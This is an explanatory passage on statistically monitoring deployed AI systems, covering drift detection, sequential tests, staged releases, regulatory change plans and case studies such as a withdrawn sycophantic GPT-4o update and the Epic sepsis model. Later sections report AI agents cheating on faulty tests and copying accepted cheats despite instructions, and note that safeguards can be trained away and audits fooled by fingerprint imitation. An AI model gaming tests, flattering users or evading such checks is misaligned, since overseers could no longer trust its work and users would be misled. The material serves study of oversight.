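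*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three such changes for medical software that predicts diagnoses and risks. In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to each input stays the same, as with the Christmas refunds. In a label shift, an outcome becomes more or less common, as flu does in winter. In concept drift, the right answer to the same input changes. For example, if a new law extends the refund period from 14 days to 30, some refusals that used to be correct become wrong.

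Comparing error rates within each type of conversation is usually enough to detect a covariate shift. Concept drift is harder to detect because the monitors need up-to-date correct answers. If the developer releases an update on the day the law changes, comparing the weeks before and after cannot show which of the two caused a difference.

### Why each version starts a new count

Suppose a perfect check of all 365 million conversations from the past year finds no leaked addresses. By the rule of three, the average leak rate over the year was below about one in 120 million. But if the developer released the current version two days ago, only two million of those conversations are evidence about it, so its leak rate could be as high as 1.5 in a million, about 180 times the limit for the whole year.

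Some evidence from older versions is still useful. Last month's figures on what customers ask for are probably still about right, because requests depend mostly on the customers. A fault that monitors found in an old version is a good thing to test for in the new one. The developer can also compare the two versions with OpenAI's replay method, although its prediction for a particular fault can be far too low.

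For error rates, the developer can give old records a reduced weight. Let n be the number of old records, p the old rate, and σ the typical change in the rate from one version to the next, which the developer can estimate from past updates. The old records are then worth about as much as this many new ones:

p(1−p) / (p(1−p)/n + σ²)

If the rate is 1% and an update typically changes it by 0.1 percentage points, 100,000 records from before the update are as informative about the current rate as about 9,000 new ones. If updates typically change the rate by 0.5 points, the equivalent is only about 400. Collecting more old records barely helps, because they cannot reduce the uncertainty about what the update did.

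This method works badly for the updates that matter most. After twenty harmless updates, σ will be small, and the developer will be slow to conclude that the next one has done damage. It is safer to use old records to improve the estimate of the rate, but to require new records before declaring a new version safe.

### How long it takes to notice a rise

Say a harm has occurred in 1 in 10,000 conversations for a long time, so the monitors know this baseline well. They want to find out whether an update has doubled it. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling (80% power). For a baseline rate p₀ and a new rate p₁, they need about this many records:

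((1.645 × √(p₀(1−p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1−p₁))) / (p₁−p₀))²

The values 1.645 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. To detect a rise from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the monitors need about 80,000 records, which takes eight days if they review 10,000 a day. In that many records, they would expect 8 cases at the old rate and 16 at the new one. If they raise the alarm at 13 cases, they will be wrong about 6% of the time when nothing has changed, and will catch a real doubling about 81% of the time.

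| Rise to detect | Records needed | Days at 10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 800 | 0.1 |
| 1 to 2 in 1,000 | 8,000 | 0.8 |
| 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 80,000 | 8 |
| 1 to 2 in 100,000 | 800,000 | 80 |

The developer replaces each version after about 15 days. Taking eight days to find out whether a version doubled the harm is therefore just about acceptable, though more than half of the version's time in use has passed by then. For a harm that starts at 1 in 100,000, the developer will have released another five versions before the result is ready. If the monitors also have to measure the baseline, detecting the rise from 1 to 2 in 10,000 takes about 185,000 records from each version.

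Real products change at a similar pace. In about a year, OpenAI released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each update combined many smaller adjustments.

### Tests that monitors can check every day

A monitor who tests the new version every day and stops at the first alarm can catch an obviously worse version on the first day instead of waiting eight. But each ordinary 5% test is another chance for a false alarm. After ten equally spaced checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is between 15% and 20%.

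A sequential test avoids this problem. To test for a rise from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the monitors keep a running score:

1. The score starts at 1 when the new version goes live.
2. Each time a record shows the harm, they multiply the score by 2, because such a record is twice as likely at the new rate.
3. Each time a record is harmless, they multiply it by 0.9998/0.9999, or about 0.9999.
4. They raise the alarm if the score ever reaches 20.

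If the rate is still 1 in 10,000, the gains and losses balance on average, so the expected score stays at 1. Because the score also cannot go below zero, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however often the monitors check and however long they continue.

Each day of 10,000 records multiplies the score by about 0.37, and each case found doubles it. Eight days with 16 cases bring the score to about 22, enough for an alarm, while eight days with 8 cases bring it to 0.09. If the update has doubled the harm, the test is no faster on average than the fixed sample, and it can take much longer. The test is more useful for larger rises. If the update has increased the harm tenfold, the score has at least a 93% chance of reaching 20 on the first day.

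The test is less suitable for later changes, such as a new kind of fraud becoming popular. After 30 ordinary days, the score has usually fallen to about 0.0001. If the rate then doubles, the score takes about another month to reach 20.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, solves this by refusing to let good days build up credit. It uses the logarithm of the same score, so the monitors add instead of multiplying. Each day they add 0.69 for every case and subtract 1, and whenever the total falls below zero they reset it to zero:

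| Day | Cases | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.31 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | +0.39 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 3 | +1.08 | 1.47 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.31 | 1.16 |
| 6 | 4 | +1.77 | 2.93 |

Because the chart keeps starting again, it will eventually give a false alarm, so the monitors set the threshold according to how often they can tolerate one. A threshold of 6 guarantees an average of at least 400 days between false alarms. At that threshold, detecting a doubling takes roughly two weeks. Dolin and colleagues cite earlier work that used these charts to track changes in the inputs to medical AI.

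The developer can combine the two methods by starting a new sequential test with each release, whose date it knows, and keeping a chart running to detect changes whose dates it does not know.

Small increases in harm can also add up unnoticed if each version is compared only with the one before it. Suppose each update makes a harm 10% more common. Detecting a rise from 1 to 1.1 in 10,000 would take about 6.4 million records, so every update will probably pass. After seven updates, the harm is almost twice as common. The developer can catch this only by also comparing new versions with a fixed older one.

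### Giving the new version to a few users first

In a staged release, a small random share of users gets the new version while everyone else keeps the old one. Outside events, such as Christmas or a change in the law, affect both groups, so a difference between them is very likely due to the update. It is better to randomize by user than by conversation, so that each person stays with one version.

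Releasing an update in stages also limits the damage. Suppose an update raises the share of mishandled conversations from 1% to 3%. If only 1% of customers have the update, and they hold about 10,000 conversations a day, it causes about 200 extra mistakes a day instead of the 20,000 it would cause if all customers had it. The monitors need to read only about 240 of these conversations for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

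A staged release is unlikely to catch rare harms. If the new version reveals an address once in ten million conversations, a two-week staged release has only about a 1.4% chance of including a case. It can also easily miss slow effects, such as a support team gradually ceasing to check the assistant's drafts, and effects that depend on how many people have the new version. For example, a trick for obtaining false refunds may spread through online forums only after everyone has the version it works on.

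### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

A staged release also depends on what the company measures. OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

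OpenAI's automated tests of the update, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. None of the tests before release specifically measured sycophancy.

A larger trial would probably not have helped. OpenAI judged its trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and people may well give a thumbs up to flattery. The update had also added the same thumbs ratings to the training signals. OpenAI thinks this weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check, although several changes that looked good separately may have contributed. The trial therefore partly repeated the mistake made in training. It would have been more useful to have someone read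 a few hundred of the trial conversations and mark those in which the model agreed with a bad idea.

OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and says it will block a release over bad behaviour even when user trials look good. During the episode, ChatGPT users had the old model, the new model, the new model with different instructions, and the old model again, all within six days. A sample from that whole period would have mixed three systems.

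### Faults in Claude's serving software and instructions

In August and September 2025, Claude's answers got worse although Anthropic had not changed the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces this to three overlapping faults in the software and servers that run them:

| Fault | Began | Effect | Models | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | Worse answers | Sonnet 4 | From 4 September |
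| Engineers misconfigured some servers | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| New code for choosing words exposed a fault in a compiler | 25–26 August | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | 4–12 September |

The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A user's later requests tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people had a much worse experience than others.

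Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation and did not investigate until late in the month. Its tests had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic also releases changes to small groups first, but this did not prevent the problem. Privacy rules kept engineers from looking at most of the bad conversations unless users had reported them. On 12 September, Anthropic reported in its public incident notice *Model output quality* (2025) that it had deployed a fix for each fault.

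A fault of this size is hard to find with general tests. Suppose the wrong server lowers the share of correct answers from 90% to 50%. If 0.8% of requests go there, the overall share falls by only 0.32 percentage points, and detecting that with 80% power takes about 55,000 test questions. If 16% of requests go there, it takes about 160 questions. If the monitors had labelled each record with the server that produced it, they could probably have found the fault by comparing a few dozen answers from each kind of server. Tests that bypass the routing software cannot find a routing fault at any sample size, which supports Anthropic's decision to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

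Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made Claude Code worse while the underlying models and the API stayed the same. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long reasoning could make the program seem frozen. It reversed this on 7 April after complaints. On 26 March, it released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, which it withdrew four days later.

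The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. One test showed a 3% drop only after Anthropic used a wider set of tests and removed lines from the instructions one at a time. Human and automated code reviews missed the idle-session bug, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. The bug appeared only in sessions left idle for an hour, so a ten-minute test in a new session could not have detected it.

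The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic now promises to gradually roll out any change that might make Claude less capable, with a "soak period" in which the change runs for a while before wider release. It also promises to have more of its staff use the same version as the public. A version label on each record can connect such complaints to their causes only if it covers the software around the model as well as the model itself. Claude Code's version number went from 2.1.101 to 2.1.116 in the ten days between the last two fixes.

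### How outsiders can detect a change

People who buy access to a model usually see only its answers and depend on the provider to announce changes. A company that resells access to another firm's model might also secretly answer some requests with a cheaper one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents a statistical check for this problem, called IRIS.

An auditor using IRIS asks for random digits or coin flips. Language models are poor at producing random sequences, and each has its own biases, such as choosing one digit too often. The auditor first collects answers from a trusted copy of the advertised model and from likely substitutes, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The auditor then sets a threshold score that few answers from the trusted copy exceed, and counts each answer above it as a "tell". The share of tells needs the same correction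 as a labeller's flags. If 5% of the real model's answers are tells, 60% of the substitute's are, and the auditor finds 21.5% in the service under test, the substitute is answering about (21.5 − 5) / (60 − 5) = 30% of the requests.

When a substitute model answered 30% of requests, Zhang and colleagues detected it 85% of the time on average, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. These figures apply to pairs of models whose answers differ enough for the method to work. If the auditor had already collected answers from the substitute, its estimated share of requests was within four percentage points of the true share. Before the audit begins, IRIS uses a small pilot to work out how many requests the audit will need.

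The experiments compare a service with a trusted copy, but an auditor could instead save a model's answers today and use them as the reference next month. This check might be too sensitive. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model and detected differences in 14, which they attribute to numerical precision and low-level software. An alarm might therefore mean only that a provider has changed its hardware.

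IRIS might also miss changes that users care about. It is not designed to detect changes in the amount of reasoning, such as Anthropic's in March 2026, and an instruction to write shorter answers may not affect coin flips. Outsiders therefore also need to regularly repeat a fixed set of realistic tasks. A dishonest provider could also try to defeat the check by training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint, which other researchers have shown is possible.

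### Agreeing changes to medical AI in advance

For most software, the developer alone decides when to release an update, but in the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change. Applying again each time would discourage makers of AI devices from improving them, so the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device.

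The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for a plan with three parts, which the August 2025 edition keeps. The maker describes the specific changes it plans, sets out how it will develop and test each one and what results the new version must achieve, and assesses the benefits and risks. Suppose the maker of software that looks for pneumonia on X-rays plans to retrain it every year, and promises to release a new version only if it finds at least 90% of cases in a specified test. Under the plan, the maker could release a version that finds 92% without a new application, but not one that finds 88%. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction.

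The guidance also recommends telling users what has changed and how well the current version performs, for example through a version history. Another rule applies when a maker seeks approval for a new device by showing that it is equivalent to an older one, as makers often do. If the older device has a change plan, the new one must be compared with the version that the FDA originally authorised, before any changes under the plan. This prevents a series of small losses in performance from lowering the standard, at least until the FDA has cleared an updated version in its own right.

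A plan controls the changes that a maker intends, but a device can also get worse because its patients or surroundings change. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. They propose two tests. The first checks whether the data has changed, and often needs no correct diagnoses. The second checks whether performance has fallen by more than an agreed margin or below a fixed minimum. Separate tests are useful because patients can change without making the software less accurate, and correct diagnoses may arrive late or never. They also want tests for particular groups of patients, since a stable average can hide a decline in one group.

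Their test of performance assumes that the software is still good enough unless the data shows otherwise, so a hospital with little data will rarely find a problem. Suppose accuracy has fallen from 90% to 85%, and the agreed margin is two percentage points. With 100 confirmed diagnoses, the test has only about a 25% chance of detecting this. A regulator could instead require the maker to show that accuracy has fallen by less than two points. If accuracy has not changed, the maker would need about 1,550 confirmed diagnoses for an 80% chance of showing this.

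Dolin and colleagues leave out generative AI, such as chatbots that advise patients. The FDA addressed it in a discussion paper on 18 August 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency asks how makers should detect changes to a model that another company supplies. It also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval if monitoring afterwards is stronger, including regular repeat tests and clinicians' review of samples. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says that the paper does not change the agency's policy.

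Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that a design change triggers new checks under the current rules, but generative AI may drift without a design change. She adds that the FDA has previously suggested accepting more uncertainty but, in her experience, has been reluctant to do so. Regular sampling would not depend on anyone announcing a change. If clinicians read 400 random consultations a month, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious errors from 2% to 4%, provided that the supplier did not replace the model during that month.

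## Identical copies in different settings

Premise 4, that a system's copies behave alike, can be false even when the copies are identical and nobody updates them. All 500 companies in the example use the same model, but their customers, instructions and order systems differ.

### One defect in every copy

The customer-service assistants at all 500 companies are exact copies, so they share any fault in the model. If one assistant gives out an address to anyone who claims to be the customer's spouse, and the fault lies in the model, that one confirmed case can justify a repair at every company.

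Copying also makes rare faults easier to find. If the assistant reveals an address once in ten million conversations, a company with 2,000 conversations a day will have a case about once every 14 years. All 500 companies together will have one every ten days. A developer that collects records from all of them can warn each company about faults that the company would probably never have found alone.

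The drawback is that a shared defect can affect every copy at once. Suppose the 500 companies used 500 unrelated systems, each with a 1% chance per year of a fault that blocks every refund. About five companies would have the fault in a typical year. If they all share one system with the same 1% chance, the average is still five a year, but all 500 fail together in about one year out of 100 and none fail in the other years. If the trigger is something that has not happened yet, such as a leap day, a sample from a year without failures cannot reveal the fault, however many copies it covers.

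Many hospitals share a supplier. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals. Over half kept their patient records in software from one company, Epic. Of the hospitals with predictive AI, 74% got at least some of it from their records supplier.

A fix doesn't always reach every copy. In 2022 Epic released a new version of its model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to address flaws in the first. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version in August 2025, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

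### The model, the setting and chance

According to *Cognitive Cells* (2026), a theoretical paper about groups of small language models, identical copies behave differently because they choose words partly at random, receive different inputs and build up different memories. Errors that come from the model itself do not average out across copies. The paper compares this to averaging the readings of many voltmeters of the same factory model, which cancels the random errors but leaves the calibration error.

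For monitoring, it helps to write the score of conversation i in setting j (1 for a mistake, 0 otherwise) as a sum:

score = μ + u_j + e_ij

Here μ is the model's average error rate, u_j is the amount by which setting j raises or lowers it, and e_ij is random variation. If μ is too high, the developer has to repair the model. If one u_j is high, the company in that setting may only need to rewrite its instructions. If a bad week was due to chance, neither has to do anything.

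Monitors can separate the setting from chance by reading several records from each of many settings. Suppose they read 100 records from each hospital that uses a system, and the average error rate is 10%. Chance alone would give the hospitals' measured rates a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. If the actual standard deviation is 7.3 points, the settings account for √(7.3² − 3²), or about 6.7 points. Dividing the square of this by the total variance gives ρ (rho), the share of the variation that comes from settings:

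ρ = 0.067² / (0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.05

In this case, even a ρ of 0.05 means that error rates of 3% at one hospital and 17% at another would not be unusual.

### Why more hospitals are better than more records

Records from one hospital partly repeat the same information, because they share that hospital's u_j. If monitors take m records from each hospital, the variance of their estimate is larger than for independent records by a factor called the design effect:

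1 + (m−1)ρ

Dividing the number of records by the design effect gives the number of independent records that would be equally informative. For 10,000 records, a ρ of 0.05 and an error rate of 10%, the results are as follows:

| Hospitals | Records from each | Design effect | Equivalent independent records | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 50.95 | About 200 | ±4.2 |
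| 100 | 100 | 5.95 | About 1,700 | ±1.4 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.45 | About 6,900 | ±0.7 |

The number of settings matters more than the number of records. If the correlation ρ between records from the same hospital is 0.05, ten hospitals can never provide more than the equivalent of 10/ρ = 200 independent records, even if the monitors read a million. A sample of 1,000 records, ten from each of 100 hospitals, provides the equivalent of about 690.

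This penalty applies when the sampled hospitals represent hospitals outside the sample. The assistant's developer can sample from all 500 companies, so it avoids the penalty when it estimates the overall rate. But 10,000 records are still too few to judge any one company.

Reading in two steps solves much of this problem. Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses refunds in 0.1% of conversations at most companies, but in 10% at one. If the developer first reads 20 conversations from each company, it has an 88% chance of finding at least one wrong refusal at that company. It will also find one at about ten of the others by chance. The developer can then read another 100 conversations from each of these 11 companies, which will almost certainly reveal the one with the 10% rate.

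### The Epic sepsis model

The first version of Epic's sepsis model is a good test of premise 4 because hundreds of US hospitals used the same fixed formula. Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUC, the chance that it gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported results for 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63, much worse than its developer, Epic, had reported. It raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%. Only about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis. The gap comes partly from how sepsis was identified, not only from the setting. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction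 tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had used billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that other outside studies of this version found AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. A later study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals found that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses (University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). One possible reason is that sepsis is harder to recognise in people who are already very ill.

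The cleanest comparison comes from Wong and colleagues, who followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems between 2023 and 2025, using one definition of sepsis. The old model ran silently while the new one raised the alerts. The old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. With samples this large, chance accounts for only about 0.01 of that spread, so nearly all of it comes from differences between the settings.

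The new version is not an exact copy, because each health system tuned it on its own past patients. It did better everywhere, but the differences remained:

| Health system | Stays with sepsis | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Alerts that were correct at that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 39% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
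| Oregon | 7.1% | 44% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 72% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 60% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at recognising sepsis when patients arrive with it than when it develops in hospital. The model's usefulness also depends on how soon a hospital does blood tests, which changing the model would not speed up. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and at Michigan this excluded 30% of sepsis cases.

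The hospital may also be the wrong unit to monitor. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested one locally trained copy of the new version on 198,494 encounters in a system of nine hospitals. Over whole encounters, the AUC was almost the same at academic, community and small rural hospitals (0.88 to 0.90). But for predictions of sepsis within eight hours, it was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A monitor who sorted these records only by hospital would have missed how much performance varied by care setting. The overall AUC also ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition of sepsis, so hospitals have to agree on a definition before they compare results.

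### AI that reads scans

Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism*, studied software that looks for blood clots in the lungs, using 30,678 scans from 17 facilities over two years. The software found 86.8% of clots, compared with 94.9% in the 499 cases its maker had submitted to the FDA. It found 99% of the large clots that straddle the main artery but 73% of those in the smallest branches, so the overall share it finds depends on which kinds of clots a hospital usually sees.

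The comparison with the FDA figure is rough because the software may have changed in between. The radiologists whose reports served as the correct answers had also seen the software's flags, which probably made the software look better than it was.

The 3,279 scans with clots give a margin of error of about ±1.2 percentage points for the overall sensitivity, if the scans are independent. If they were spread evenly, each facility would have only about 190 of them in two years, and its margin of error would be nearly ±5 points. A single facility would therefore take years to notice a moderate problem from its own scans.

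Small local samples can also make settings look more different than they are. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* compared four centres that used the same software with the same threshold. The software's sensitivity for nodules and masses ranged from 58% to 83% across the centres. But one centre had only 8 such cases and another had 12, so chance may explain much of the gap. The paper presents the differences as descriptive.

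### Central and local monitoring

These results support dividing the work between developers and hospitals. The developer is best placed to look for faults in the model because it can pool records from many settings, but each hospital has to check whether the system works for its own patients. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* compares this local check to an antibiogram, a hospital's record of which antibiotics work against its local bacteria. Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, warns that a decline at one hospital can go unnoticed for months. In 2024, only 58.1% of US hospitals with machine learning in their records systems evaluated and monitored it after introducing it (*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*).

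A hospital with few records can combine its own rate with the average for all hospitals. If it has n records, its own rate should get this weight:

nρ / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

At a ρ of 0.05, 20 local records get a weight of about half in a hospital's estimate of its own error rate, and 100 get 84%. If a hospital finds four mistakes in 20 records (20%) and the average elsewhere is 10%, its best estimate is about 15%. This weighting pulls the estimate for a truly bad hospital towards the average, so an alarming local figure is a reason to read more records.

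Hospitals can compare results without sharing patient data. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a system that monitors all sites while each site keeps control of its own data. The system tracks changes in the scans, in the software's predictions and in how often clinicians agree with them, so it does not need a constant supply of confirmed diagnoses. So far it has been tested only in a simulation with two sites, and agreement is an imperfect substitute for accuracy, since clinicians and software can make the same mistake.

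### Two assistants, one with a year of memories

Suppose two people use the same personal assistant. One turns its memory off, and the other lets it keep notes for a year on their work, opinions and family. Both copies still run the same model. If a monitoring team has tested only the copy without memories, do its results apply to the other?

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested how much a saved note can change an agent's later answers. They ran 1,600 tasks on 16 models in two agent frameworks, the software that gives a model its tools and memory. In each task, a user made a questionable claim in one chat, and the researchers then asked related questions in a new chat. The agent could carry the claim over only by writing it down. In one case, a user insisted that throwing things away is never right, and the agent saved this as a preference.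 When the user later asked for a guide to decluttering, the agent instead told them to have a client catalogue every belonging.

The later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs when the agent had saved it and 35.6% when it had not. Agents may be more likely to save claims they would have accepted anyway, which could explain some of this gap. But a strong instruction not to save anything brought the failure rate down to that of runs without a note, so the notes probably cause many of the failures. In 38.8% of runs, the note also presented the claim with more authority than the user had.

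The framework mattered just as much. The model GLM-5.1 failed 69.6% of the time in one framework and 20.7% in the other, while MiniMax-M2.7 failed 37.5% of the time in the first and 76.2% in the second. Monitors therefore cannot apply the same correction for the framework to every model.

Copies can also come to behave differently without having different users. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), thirteen agents running the same model started from identical conditions on a simulated island. Every hour the researchers reset the island but let the agents keep their notes. After 30 hours the agents had taken up a wide variety of activities. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when researchers swapped two agents' memories and conversation histories, the agents' later behaviour changed.

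How long the two assistants count as the same therefore depends on the behaviour being monitored. If the model misreads dates, both copies probably misread them, even after a year. But a single note may be enough to make one copy flatter users more than the other. A reasonable rule is to treat two copies as the same for a given behaviour as long as evidence about one predicts what the other will do closely enough to act on.

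Monitors can test this, with the user's permission, by putting the same requests to both copies and repeating each request to allow for chance. They should use a temporary duplicate of the memory, because the test itself could add notes to the original. If they test only whether memory makes the assistant worse, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 30 independent conversations with each copy give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 36% to 68%. To have the same chance of detecting a harm that rises from 1 to 2 in 10,000 conversations, they would need about 185,000 with each copy, which is more than one person will ever have. For rare harms, monitors have to pool users whose assistants have kept memories for similar lengths of time, and sample from each group.

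Memory also weakens the argument that one repair fixes every copy, because an update that makes the model harder to deceive does not delete notes saved before it. Mao and colleagues found that editing the stored note worked better than correcting the agent in conversation, but editing still only reduced failures from 36.3% to 30.3% in one framework and from 37.9% to 31.6% in the other.

### Agents that copy one another

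When agents work together, each one is part of the others' setting. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that could see a teammate's cheat that the system had marked as accepted.

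A small change in wording also had a large effect. When the instructions said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents in teams did.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, no agent cheated. The experiment used thousands of agents but only two problems, so it is weak evidence about how far cheating would spread in other work.

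The experiments with smaller teams used more problems and varied what agents could see, so they are better evidence that agents copy one another. Most used a single OpenAI model and a planted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

Testing agents one at a time would have missed most of this behaviour. A random sample of records from a working network would show what share of agents cheat but reveal little about how cheating spreads. In a network of 256 agents with six neighbours each, a 5% sample contains about 13 agents and both ends of only about two of the 768 links. To see who copied whom, monitors have to sample whole teams and read all of their records, including shared files and messages.

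They also need many teams. If agents in a team tend to cheat together or not at all, so that the correlation ρ within teams is 0.5, the records of 256 agents from one team give about as much information as those of two independent agents.

Catching a cheat may not stop it from spreading either. In another of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the shared record. Of the 172 agents that saw it, 59 went on to cheat. Vaid did not test whether removing the code would have stopped them.

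## Modified copies and open weights

Premise 4 is harder to defend once someone has altered the model itself. Twenty of the 500 companies in the example have done this by training the model on their own past correspondence. If the developer hosts these copies, it still receives their records and can withdraw any copy. It would lose both abilities if it published the model's weights for anyone to download.

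### Whether a test of the original applies to a copy

Developers test one model before release, and a modified copy may fail tests that the original passed. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a few hundred dollars of computing can remove a model's safety training, and no mechanism ensures that anybody tests the result before people use it. Developers can also weaken a model's safeguards unintentionally through further training on ordinary, harmless data, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). A company could therefore make its assistant less safe just by teaching it the house style. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a standard safety document with a notice that its findings cover only one release.

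Evidence that a model has a fault applies to modified copies more reliably than evidence that it is safe. Copies probably share the original's faults unless someone has trained them away, and as Tse and colleagues point out, a fix reaches only those who choose to adopt it. But the original's refusal of dangerous requests is weak evidence that a copy will refuse them too.

Filtering hazardous material out of training data makes a model much more resistant to later harmful training than patching the model afterwards does, although a user can still supply the missing information. The results of filtering vary. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that one attempt was ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

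### No records and no recall

Someone who runs downloaded weights on their own machine can switch off any separate filter, train away the model's built-in safeguards, and share the result without the developer receiving any record. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update within days, but it can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues compared the two. Misuse of altered models is already common. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes modified open-weight image models as the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

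A developer can at least collect records before it publishes the weights. Z.AI, a Chinese developer that helped write Tse and colleagues' framework, first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then offered wider access, and published the weights last. While a developer hosts a model, it can learn how people ordinarily use it, but anyone planning to misuse the model has a reason to wait for the download. Casper and colleagues found no mention of staged release in the documentation of the ten most downloaded open model families of 2025, though some developers may have staged releases without reporting it.

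### How many modified copies there are

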